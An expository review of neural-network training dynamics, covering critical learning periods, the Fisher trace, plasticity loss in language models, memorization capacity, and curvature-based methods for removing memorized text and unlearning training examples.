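*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, replaces the transition probability with standard convergence theory. It relates the number of training steps to the largest curvature, M, and the distance, r, from the initial weights to a solution. In the worst case, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/M needs about (Mr/ε)² steps to make the gradient shorter than ε. For the bowl with one weight, M = 1, r = 2 and ε = 0.1 give 400 steps, although a single step at this learning rate would reach the minimum exactly. The bound is therefore loose, but it involves no noise and no sum over paths.

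It also separates two reasons why fine-tuning may be slow, distance and curvature. The distance r tends to be small, because pre-trained weights are often close to good solutions for the new task. Curvature varies more freely, since rescaling can raise it without changing the function the network computes. When the researchers increased the largest singular value of a weight matrix (the most it can stretch an input), the largest curvature and the number of steps to convergence rose.

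## What early training fixes and later training forgets

The example of a network that trains on blurred images and then fails to adapt to sharp ones comes from research on critical learning periods. In animals, a critical period is a stage of early development when a temporary loss of sensory input does lasting harm. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damages vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in artificial networks.

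### Starting on blurred images

In "Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks", Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first epochs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained it for another 160 epochs on sharp images, as many as a network that never saw blurred images received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, in some cases three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began late in training.

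Other deficits were less harmful. Networks that began with upside-down images, or with the ten labels consistently swapped, recovered almost completely. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photos. Achille and colleagues argue that the network learns something false from blurred images, namely that images have no fine detail. In networks that began with blurred images, the first-layer filters stayed smooth even after long training on sharp ones.

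The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network on MNIST, with the Adam optimizer and with a constant learning rate. It was stronger in deeper networks.

Whether the damage is permanent depends on the learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% per epoch. After 100 blurred epochs the rate has fallen to 0.0048, so the learning rates of the 160 sharp epochs add up to only 4.8% of what they would have been without the blurred epochs. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the blur ended almost closed the gap in accuracy. Restarting at a low rate made recovery worse. This may explain why Achille and colleagues found a critical period even with a constant rate, which was only 0.001.

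Pawlak also replaced the blurred phase with training on just 1,000 sharp images. This did more harm than blur, but resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely. These networks could still learn what they had missed, but they needed larger steps than the original schedule allowed.

### The Fisher trace

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues tracked the trace of the Fisher matrix, which they use as a measure of the information in the weights. In training without a deficit, the trace rose steeply at first. It then fell once test accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy continued to improve slightly. They read this as a memorization phase followed by a forgetting phase, in which the network drops redundant connections and irrelevant detail. (The information bottleneck theory has two similar phases, but for activations.)

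The trace was high at about the same epochs at which the network was most sensitive to blur. The match is less striking than it looks, because both curves rise and fall once, and the formula that relates them has three adjustable constants. The trace was normally concentrated in the middle layers, but after 100 epochs of blur it had moved to the upper ones. It moved back if the blur ended early enough.

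Achille and colleagues suggest that the network passes through a narrow, sharply curved bottleneck in the loss landscape and then gets trapped in the wide valley beyond it. Pawlak's result counts against this explanation, unless a high learning rate can get the network back out of the valley.

#### A rise and fall without forgetting

The trace can rise and fall in a network that forgets nothing. Suppose every training photo shows a dog, and the network has two weights, a and b, whose product is the log-odds of "dog". The network therefore gives "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), and the Fisher trace is

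tr F = p(1 − p)(a² + b²)

The table follows the network as both weights grow from 0.1 to 3.

| Both weights | Probability of "dog" | Loss (nats) | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The trace rises at first because each weight's influence on the output is proportional to the other weight. It later falls because p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes confident. Throughout training, the network learns only to answer "dog" and does not unlearn this.

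The Gaussian code length can even move in the opposite direction. With a pre-distribution of width 1, moving both weights from 1 to 3 adds 8 nats for their greater distance from zero. The lower curvature saves at most 2.6 nats. (With a much wider pre-distribution, the total could fall.)

Rescaling the weights is another possible cause, because it can change the trace without changing the outputs. For example, in a layer followed by normalization, doubling the length of the weight vector divides that layer's trace by four. Both of Achille and colleagues' main architectures have such layers, so changes in the lengths of their weight vectors could partly cause a shift of the trace from the middle layers to the upper ones.

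These explanations make different predictions:

| Possible cause of the fall | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Confident outputs | Rescale the output scores to a fixed spread before computing the trace | The fall disappears |
| Longer weight vectors | Multiply each normalized layer's trace by the squared length of its weights | The fall disappears |
| Forgetting of examples | At each checkpoint, try to tell training images from new ones | This gets harder as the trace falls |

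Achille and colleagues confirmed that the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix follows the same trend as its trace. This doesn't separate the causes, since confidence and rescaling affect both measures.

A remark in a later paper points to confidence. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, compare the Fisher matrix with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

F = E[Jᵀ A J] and G = E[Jᵀ J]

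J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the weights. A is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores, and it depends only on the predicted probabilities. For two classes and a single log-odds score, A is p(1 − p). Golatkar and colleagues report that the size of G stayed roughly constant during training while the Fisher trace rose and then fell. Longer weight vectors would also have reduced G, so growing confidence is the more likely cause of the fall. Growing confidence can't explain the initial rise, because an untrained network is already about as uncertain as it can be.

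The order in which networks learn examples also fits poorly with the idea that they memorize first and forget later. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that SGD learns correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. The network would then learn mislabelled examples late, when the trace of the Fisher information may already be falling. A direct test would be to train a network on data with some random labels and check whether its accuracy on those labels ever drops as the trace falls.

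### Regularization at different times

To test when regularization matters during training, Golatkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off partway through. The test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout, and stopping it after 100 epochs made no measurable difference. Waiting until epoch 50 to start it gave an error of about 7%. The training loss reached nearly zero in every run that stopped weight decay early.

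The networks trained with weight decay only early on still generalized well, even though they finished training on the unregularized loss. They weren't stuck, since their weights kept changing after weight decay stopped. Classical theory would predict a different result, because in a convex problem training ends at the same minimum whatever happened earlier, so only the final loss function matters.

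The learning rate complicates this result too, because weight decay shrinks the weights by an amount proportional to it. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so weight decay was stronger early in training. The table compares the gain in test accuracy from 50 epochs of weight decay with the relative strength of the decay over those epochs.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Relative strength |
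|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 | 1 |
| 25–75 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| 50–100 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Between the last two rows, the strength falls to about half, but the gain falls to a sixth. So timing seems to matter apart from strength, unless the gain depends on strength very nonlinearly. Training with a constant learning rate would settle the question, but when Golatkar and colleagues tried it, the error nearly doubled, so the result was inconclusive. The effect of data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, depended much less on timing.

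#### Does a high early trace help or hurt?

Among Golatkar and colleagues' networks, those with a higher peak in the Fisher trace had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92. The final trace's correlation with accuracy was only 0.29, which was not statistically significant. When Jastrzębski and colleagues varied the learning rate, however, networks with a high trace in the first few epochs did worse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

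Rescaling may explain the contradiction. Golatkar and colleagues varied weight decay in networks with normalization layers, where shrinking the weights raises the trace and also acts like raising the learning rate. So weight decay could increase both the trace and the accuracy without either causing the other.

Jastrzębski and colleagues went beyond correlations by adding a term to the loss that penalized the trace. A small convolutional network reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the best learning rate and 71.3% with a much smaller one. With the penalty, the smaller rate gave 79.7%. The penalty had to start early to have its full effect. It also reduced memorization. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels were randomized, it raised another network's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%, because it slowed the learning of wrong labels more than correct ones.

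This is good evidence that limiting gradients early in training can help. The Fisher trace itself may not be essential, since a similar penalty with completely random labels worked about as well.

#### Early learning rate and later curvature

The learning rate at the start of training also limits how sharp the loss landscape becomes. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) proposes that curvature grows early in training until SGD is on the verge of instability, called the break-even point. With a high learning rate, training reaches this point sooner and at a lower curvature, and stays out of sharper regions afterwards.

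For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature during training was 26 at a learning rate η of 0.1 and 211 at 0.01. The stability limit for full-batch training, 2/η, is 20 and 200 at these rates. The curvature peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy. Smaller batches also led to lower peaks.

Jastrzębski and colleagues note that with the cross-entropy loss, the largest curvature falls to zero as the loss does. This is the confidence effect again, so low curvature at the end of training is weak evidence about the region the network passed through earlier.

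Settings used early in training can affect the result even after they change. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularization and one with weak, then continued eight runs from each with weak regularization. The runs from the strongly regularized network, which had a lower Fisher trace early in training, tended to end in flatter minima. This agrees with the branching experiment on MNIST, in which noise had less influence after the freezing time.

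### Critical periods without noise

Early training can have lasting effects even without batch noise. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained networks without nonlinearities on the full dataset at every step, with a constant learning rate. Only one of their two kinds of experiment shows a loss of accuracy.

In one simple model, the input reaches the output through two parallel paths, like signals from two eyes. With four weights and an input of 1, the output is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, and the target is 1. If the second path is blocked at the start of training, the first path learns the whole task and a₁a₂ reaches 1. The error is then zero, so there is no gradient to change b₁ and b₂ when the block ends. Blocking the second path after both products have reached 0.5 has no effect. The early block determines which path produces the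 output, but the network computes the same function with or without it.

The second experiment does involve generalization, since the network must fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix. The matrix has rank 5, meaning it is a sum of five simple patterns, and the network represents it as a product of several weight matrices. When training starts from small weights, gradient descent tends to find a low-rank solution, because in deep networks large patterns grow much faster than small ones. At depth three, a pattern of strength σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(4/3), so under the same gradient a pattern of strength 0.01 changes about 460 times more slowly than one of strength 1.

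Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network on a different, rank-10 matrix, then on the rank-5 matrix for 30,000 epochs. If the first phase was long enough, the network filled in the missing entries less accurately than one trained only on the rank-5 matrix. The extra patterns from the first task helped to fit the known entries, so reducing the training error did not require removing them.

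This harm depends on how much data there is. A rank-5 matrix of this size has 975 free parameters, and a rank-10 matrix has 1,900. With 2,000 known entries, solutions of too high a rank can fit almost as well as the right one. With 4,000 entries, the harm disappeared. Starting with a matrix of lower rank also did no harm. A network with a single weight matrix showed no effect, but such a network can't fill in missing entries anyway.

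So neither SGD noise nor nonlinearity is required. The effect in this model depends on depth and on data that allow several solutions, so that the training path determines which one the network reaches. Reachability was meant to capture this dependence on the path. Noise could still help a network recover. Pawlak's higher learning rate increases the noise, but it also enlarges the steps and lowers the stability limit.

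### Language models that train for too long

Language models can also become harder to train, even when nothing was wrong with their early data. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this on transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, each model was copied, and the copy trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages. The copy's average validation loss during this training measures how quickly the model learns.

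At first, more training generally helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The average loss of the model with 314 million weights fell by more than 1.5% from its value after the first cycle. Eventually the trend reversed in every model, right after the first cycle in the two smallest but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. By then that model had seen 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per weight. The reversal came later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubles the delay.

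Pawlak's remedy is unlikely to be enough here. The learning rate returned to the same constant value for each new language, and the optimizer started afresh, so neither a falling rate nor outdated optimizer settings can explain the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the decline when they mixed the languages throughout training instead of alternating them. Weights grew and some neurons became inactive, but the study did not identify a single cause. Its largest model is also far smaller than current commercial models, so predictions about those are extrapolations.

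Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, a version first trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one first trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming steadily more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning.

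In the image networks, by contrast, the Fisher trace fell late in training, so small changes to the weights had less effect on the outputs. This may be because an image network can become confident about every training label, while a language model can't be certain of the next word in most text. Growing confidence could hide an increase in sensitivity in the image networks that would be easier to see in a language model.

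None of this shows that language models have a critical period in the original sense, in which early experience matters more than later experience. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports the opposite for speech models, which did better in a second language when their training on it started later. According to the same paper, text models don't reproduce the human critical period unless researchers deliberately reduce their plasticity.

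Early experience can still leave traces. *Lost but not erased* (2026) switched speech models abruptly from one language to another without changing their plasticity. The first language left lasting structures in the models that could help with later learning, even where no measurable skill in it remained.

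## Where memorized examples are stored and how they can be removed

A network can keep traces of a single training example, much as the speech models kept traces of their first language. The network may stop reproducing a passage while its weights still contain information about it, so changing the output is not enough to delete the example.

### How much fits in the weights

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide the information a language model contains about its training data into generalization, which is about the process that produced the data (such as the grammar of English), and unintended memorization, which is about the particular dataset. If a sentence takes 60 bits to encode with a good general model of English and 20 bits with the trained model, the 40-bit difference is unintended memorization.

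With real text, an estimate of how much a model has memorized depends on which model one accepts as a good general model. Random data avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorized them. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that GPT-type models can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight.

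Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many simple facts a model can store, such as the capital of a country, and found a limit of 2 bits per weight. This held even after they rounded every weight to 8 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small two-layer transformers that had to memorize random labels. They count the memorized bits as

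M = Σᵢ [log₂ V + log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where V is the number of possible labels. With ten labels, a memorized label that gets a probability of 0.9 counts as 3.17 bits, and a uniform guess counts as zero. The largest M that their models reached was about 0.785 bits per weight. This count includes only the labels and not the inputs, which may explain part of the difference. All these figures also describe what a particular training procedure managed to store, and the weights could perhaps hold more.

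Even at the highest figure, 3.6 bits per weight, a language model has little room compared with its training data. The smallest OLMo2 model has about a billion weights and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so it can store less than a thousandth of a bit per token. A 48-token passage that would otherwise take 4.5 bits per token needs about 216 bits. If the model stored nothing else, it could hold about 17 million such passages, or 0.02% of its training text. The small Inception network, by contrast, had plenty of room for its 50,000 random labels.

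#### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues report that models memorize until their capacity is full. With still larger datasets, unintended memorization falls and the models begin to generalize, which suggests that a network generalizes because it has run out of capacity to memorize.

Song and Ye tested a related idea on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They trained transformers to divide modulo a prime number p, using half of all possible problems. For p = 113, memorizing the 6,328 training answers takes about 43,000 bits, which would fill a model with 55,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight. Models with considerably more capacity than this still generalized without delay, so spare capacity alone was not enough to make memorization come first.

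The speed of memorization explains this better. Song and Ye measured how long models took to fit random labels that filled a fraction f of their capacity, and the number of epochs was roughly

12.07 · exp(11.1 f)

This gives 37 epochs for a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for half. A small model therefore finds the rule of division before it can memorize the answers, while a large one memorizes first. The model size at which these two times are equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. The fitted curves, extrapolated to larger datasets, predicted that no model would grok reliably for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

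### Sharp for one example, flat on average

To find where a network stores a memorized example, researchers have looked at the curvature of the loss. Earlier studies of single examples found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp. A small change to the weights is enough to destroy the memory. Averaged over the whole dataset, however, the directions that matter for memorized examples should be flat, because the Fisher matrix is an average over examples:

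F = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix for example i alone. Suppose one direction in weight space adjusts an edge detector that all 50,000 photos use, and another affects only the mislabelled cat photo.

| Direction | Curvature for the mislabelled cat | Curvature for any other photo | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mislabelled cat | 100 | 0 | 0.002 |

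The loss on the cat photo alone is 1,000 times more sharply curved in the second direction than in the first. The average loss over all 50,000 photos is 50 times flatter in the second direction, because the other 49,999 photos add no curvature there. Moving the weights by 0.1 in this direction raises the loss on the cat by 0.5 nats but the average loss by only 0.00001 nats.

A direction with low average curvature can still contain information, because the code length of the weights depends on the curvature of the total loss, which is 100 in the cat's direction. At β = 1 and with a pre-distribution of width 1, the cat's direction takes 2.6 bits and the edge detector's takes 5.4, not counting their distance from zero.

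The argument assumes that different memorized examples use different directions and that each example occurs only once. If the mislabelled photo appeared 1,000 times in the dataset, the average curvature in its direction would be 2, well above the edge detector's. So curvature separates directions that many examples use from directions that few use, which is only roughly the same as separating general rules from memorized content.

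### Removing flat directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this argument to edit language models. Their method changes the weight matrices of the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. A matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 weights has a Fisher matrix with about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, far too many to compute. They therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices:

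1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix W, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output. The gradients use next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires.
2. Average aaᵀ over the tokens to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Compute the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair (i, j) defines a direction in weight space with an approximate curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
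4. Express W in these directions, with coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the coefficients with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

If G has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 5 and 1, the four curvatures are their products, 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first two make up 91% of the total, so a threshold of 90% keeps their coefficients and removes the other two.

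K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent, which exaggerates how much averaging shrinks the curvature from a single example. Suppose the cat's curvature of 100 is the product of a squared activation of 10 and a squared gradient of 10, both in directions that no other photo uses. The true average is 100/50,000, or 0.002, but K-FAC averages the two factors separately and gets (10/50,000)², or 0.00000004. This helps push memorized examples to the bottom of the ranking, but it would do the same to any rarely used skill.

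#### Effects on recitation

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text activates the flat directions more than other text does. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. In one late layer of the OLMo2 model with 7 billion weights, the flattest half of the activation directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

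They then edited three of the 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices. They compared this with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. SVD truncation removes the weakest components of a weight matrix without using any data. The table shows how many memorized passages each model still completed exactly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

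| Model | Edit | Training text | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7 billion weights | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7 billion weights | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7 billion weights | SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1 billion weights | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion weights | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
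| 1 billion weights | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1 billion weights | SVD truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on passages like those in the first column of results but not on the quotes, and it suppressed the quotes much less. The K-FAC edit needs no list of memorized passages, although Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token.

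In the larger model, SVD truncation did about as well as K-FAC without using any information about the loss, which weakens the case for curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest components of a weight matrix may happen to line up with the directions of high curvature, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the quotes in the smaller model.

The K-FAC edit also did better than SVD truncation in an image network. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of the randomly labelled photos their memorized label and 10.5% their true label. After it, those shares were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new photos had risen from 67.0% to 71.7%. With SVD truncation, the model gave 58.9% of the randomly labelled photos their true label, and its accuracy on new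 photos was 67.8%.

#### Effects on facts, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit affected other abilities of the 7-billion-weight model very unevenly.

| Task | Before | After K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia questions with the relevant article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
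| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

On the benchmarks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's in logical reasoning, 74% to 86% in recalling facts and 66% to 74% in mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same solution as the original model up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260.

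The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions that most text doesn't need. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about this. The averaging argument can't distinguish these explanations, because a correct procedure that few tokens use also has low average curvature.

The results for facts fit the idea that frequency matters. The edited model was about as accurate as before on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. It also still recited the preamble to the US Constitution, which probably appears many times in the training data.

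### Random images and wrong labels

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the argument on networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without K-FAC. They trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with 500 added images of random noise with random labels and the other with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones. Both networks fitted all their training data. The researchers then projected one layer's weights onto its k sharpest directions and measured what the network could still classify.

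In the network with random images, the first layer needed only about 45 directions for nearly maximum accuracy on real photos, both old and new. With those directions, the network classified under 30% of the random images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. In the last layer, accuracy on real and random images rose together as k increased, and the sharpest 5% of the directions were enough for both. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of the two kinds of image have merged by the last layer.

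The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, so 500 random images can't each have a separate direction there. Bernstein and colleagues measured how widely the examples share each direction with the participation ratio

Ψ = (Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

where cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes. Ψ is 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. From the sharpest to the flattest directions in the first layer, it fell by a factor of about ten. Real photos dominated the sharpest directions and random images the flattest, as expected, but the flat directions were far from belonging to single images.

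Wrong labels were harder to separate, because mislabelled and correctly labelled photos contributed to the first layer's directions in the same proportion throughout. This is plausible, since a photo of a cat activates the same edge detectors whatever its label. Projection still lowered accuracy on the wrong labels more than on the right ones, and the network gave many mislabelled photos their true label.

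The separation also depended on which data Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, it was clear when they used only correctly labelled photos and much weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. For all layers together, it largely disappeared when they used the full training set. This limits the method's usefulness for cleaning up a network, because someone who already knows which labels are wrong could retrain without those photos.

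#### Memorized tasks

A transformer can also memorize tasks instead of examples. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small one on sequences of 20 pairs (x, y), where y = w · x and the hidden vector w, which defined the task, stayed the same within a sequence. To predict the next y, the model had to infer w from the earlier pairs. When the training data contained only a few different vectors, the model first improved on sequences with new vectors, then got worse on them as it memorized the training vectors.

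Projecting the MLP in the second of the model's three blocks onto its sharpest directions made predictions worse for the memorized vectors and better for new ones, closing about half of the gap to the best model from earlier in training. The same projection in any other part of the model only did harm. So the model had not completely lost its ability to generalize during overfitting, and the memorized tasks were interfering with that ability.

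#### Why removal can improve a network

Bernstein and colleagues reproduce the effect in a linear model with r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify an example but have nothing to do with its label. If some of the n training labels are wrong, the fit uses the barcodes to reproduce the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces the average squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

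(variance of the label noise) · d/(n − r − d − 1)

For n = 1,000, r = 9 and d = 495, the reduction equals the variance of the label noise. With 10,000 examples, it is only 5% of that variance, because chance matches between the barcodes and the errors are weaker.

This formula assumes that we can tell the two kinds of features apart. A projection has to rely on curvature, so it cannot separate an informative feature from the barcodes if that feature varies too little. In the case with 1,000 examples, the feature's variance must be above about 1.7, compared with 1 for each barcode. Removing flat directions also removes useful features that fall below this threshold. When few labels are wrong, this loss can outweigh the benefit, and it is then best to remove nothing. Something like this may have happened to arithmetic in OLMo2.

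### Deleting chosen examples

The edits described so far suppress memorization in general. Bernstein and colleagues call this de-memorization and distinguish it from unlearning, which makes the network forget chosen examples. They also tried unlearning a single example by removing the sharpest directions of its Fisher matrix. Removing nine directions for one random image lowered test accuracy on real photos only from 84.3% to 83.4%. But accuracy on the whole set of random images fell from 100% to 75.6%, so the method also damaged memorization of other random images.

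A person who asks a company to delete her photo needs a stronger guarantee than a wrong prediction. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, define forgetting by comparison with a network that never saw the data. Let D be the full dataset and Dᵣ the part to keep. After training on D, one applies a "scrubbing" function S to the weights w. The remaining information about the deleted examples is at most

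KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) )

on average. The second distribution comes from training on Dᵣ alone and applying some function S₀ that doesn't depend on the deleted examples. If the divergence is zero, no test of the weights can reveal whether the network ever trained on them. The limit applies to every possible test, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy this definition but make the network useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimize the loss on the retained data plus λ times the divergence. A larger λ removes more information but lowers accuracy more.

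#### A step and some noise

Their method first moves the weights towards where they would have been without the deleted examples, then adds noise to hide the remaining difference. Take a network with one weight and 100 examples, each with a loss of ½(w − t)². The target t is 1 for 99 of them and 3 for the last. Training ends at the average target, 1.02. To delete the last example, one takes a Newton step on the loss of the other 99, which divides the gradient by the curvature:

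1.02 − (99 × 0.02)/99 = 1.00

The step ends exactly where training without the last example would have ended, but only because the loss is quadratic. In a real network the step leaves an error, which the noise has to mask.

If the two weights differ by d and the noise has width s, the divergence is d²/(2s²). Without the Newton step, d is 0.02, and noise of width 0.01 leaves 2 nats of information. An attacker who knows both possible weights and has to guess whether the example was in the training data would be right 84% of the time. Noise of width 0.04 leaves 0.125 nats, and the attacker would be right 60% of the time, not much better than chance. If a Newton step first reduces d to 0.005, noise of width 0.01 gives the same protection.

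Noise also raises the loss on the retained data, by ½hs² for a curvature h. Adding this to λd²/(2s²) and minimizing gives

s² = d √(λ/h)

A direction with a hundredth of another's curvature therefore gets noise about three times as wide. Golatkar and colleagues use the Fisher matrix of the retained data to shape the noise in this way. According to the averaging argument, memorized examples also tend to be in flat directions, so the noise should destroy them with little other damage. But the experiments with OLMo2 suggest it could also destroy rare skills.

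The bound compares training runs with the same random seed and is small only if removing a few examples hardly changes the final parameters. If a single batch could change which valley of the loss the network ends in, the distance d could be large.

#### Access to the weights or only to the outputs

In the two-weight network with output w₁w₂, deleting an example might move the ideal weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) without changing any prediction. Someone who can read the weights could use this difference to detect the deleted example, but someone who can only query the network could not.

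Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, bound how much an attacker who sees only a network's outputs can learn about the forgotten data. The bound depends on how much those outputs differ from the outputs of a network trained without that data, relative to the effect of the added noise on them. It grows with the number of queries instead of the number of weights. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the bound for an attacker who sees the weights, at the same accuracy. They warn that an attacker may still learn a lot from specially designed inputs. Hiding an answer from the output is not forgetting by their definition, because the weights still contain the information.

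They also replaced the Newton step with one based on a linear approximation of the network around its pre-trained weights, which works well if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. This brought the scrubbed weights closer to those of a network trained without the deleted data, so they needed to add less noise.

### Deletion in current language models

Researchers can't easily check whether a deletion from a large language model meets Golatkar and colleagues' definition, because they would have to retrain the model without the deleted text for comparison. Most tests instead check whether the model still produces the text. Merullo and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their edit removes memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface after further training.

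Some of the removed text resurfaces without any training. Shifting the position at which the prompt began roughly doubled the average exact match with a memorized passage, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the K-FAC edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. An earlier study had found increases from 19 to 35 tokens for gradient ascent, so the newer methods are better in this respect.

Suppression can draw attention to the deleted text. After the BalancedSubnet edit, the 7-billion-weight model often answered memorized prompts by repeating the word "measure". A model that had never seen the passage would have written an ordinary continuation, so an attacker could use the repetition to find out which passages someone had tried to remove. Golatkar and colleagues call this kind of exposure the Streisand effect and cite it as a reason not to define forgetting as high loss on the deleted examples.

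Poor recall after fine-tuning does not prove that facts were deleted either. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a language model that became worse at recalling old facts as it learned new ones. Removing a single direction after fine-tuning restored much of the old recall, so much of the apparently lost information was still in the weights. The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so the edited model should be compared with the unedited model at an earlier stage of training, when it knew equally many new facts. At 34% accuracy on new facts about real entities, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. At 66% accuracy, the figures were 79% and 72%.

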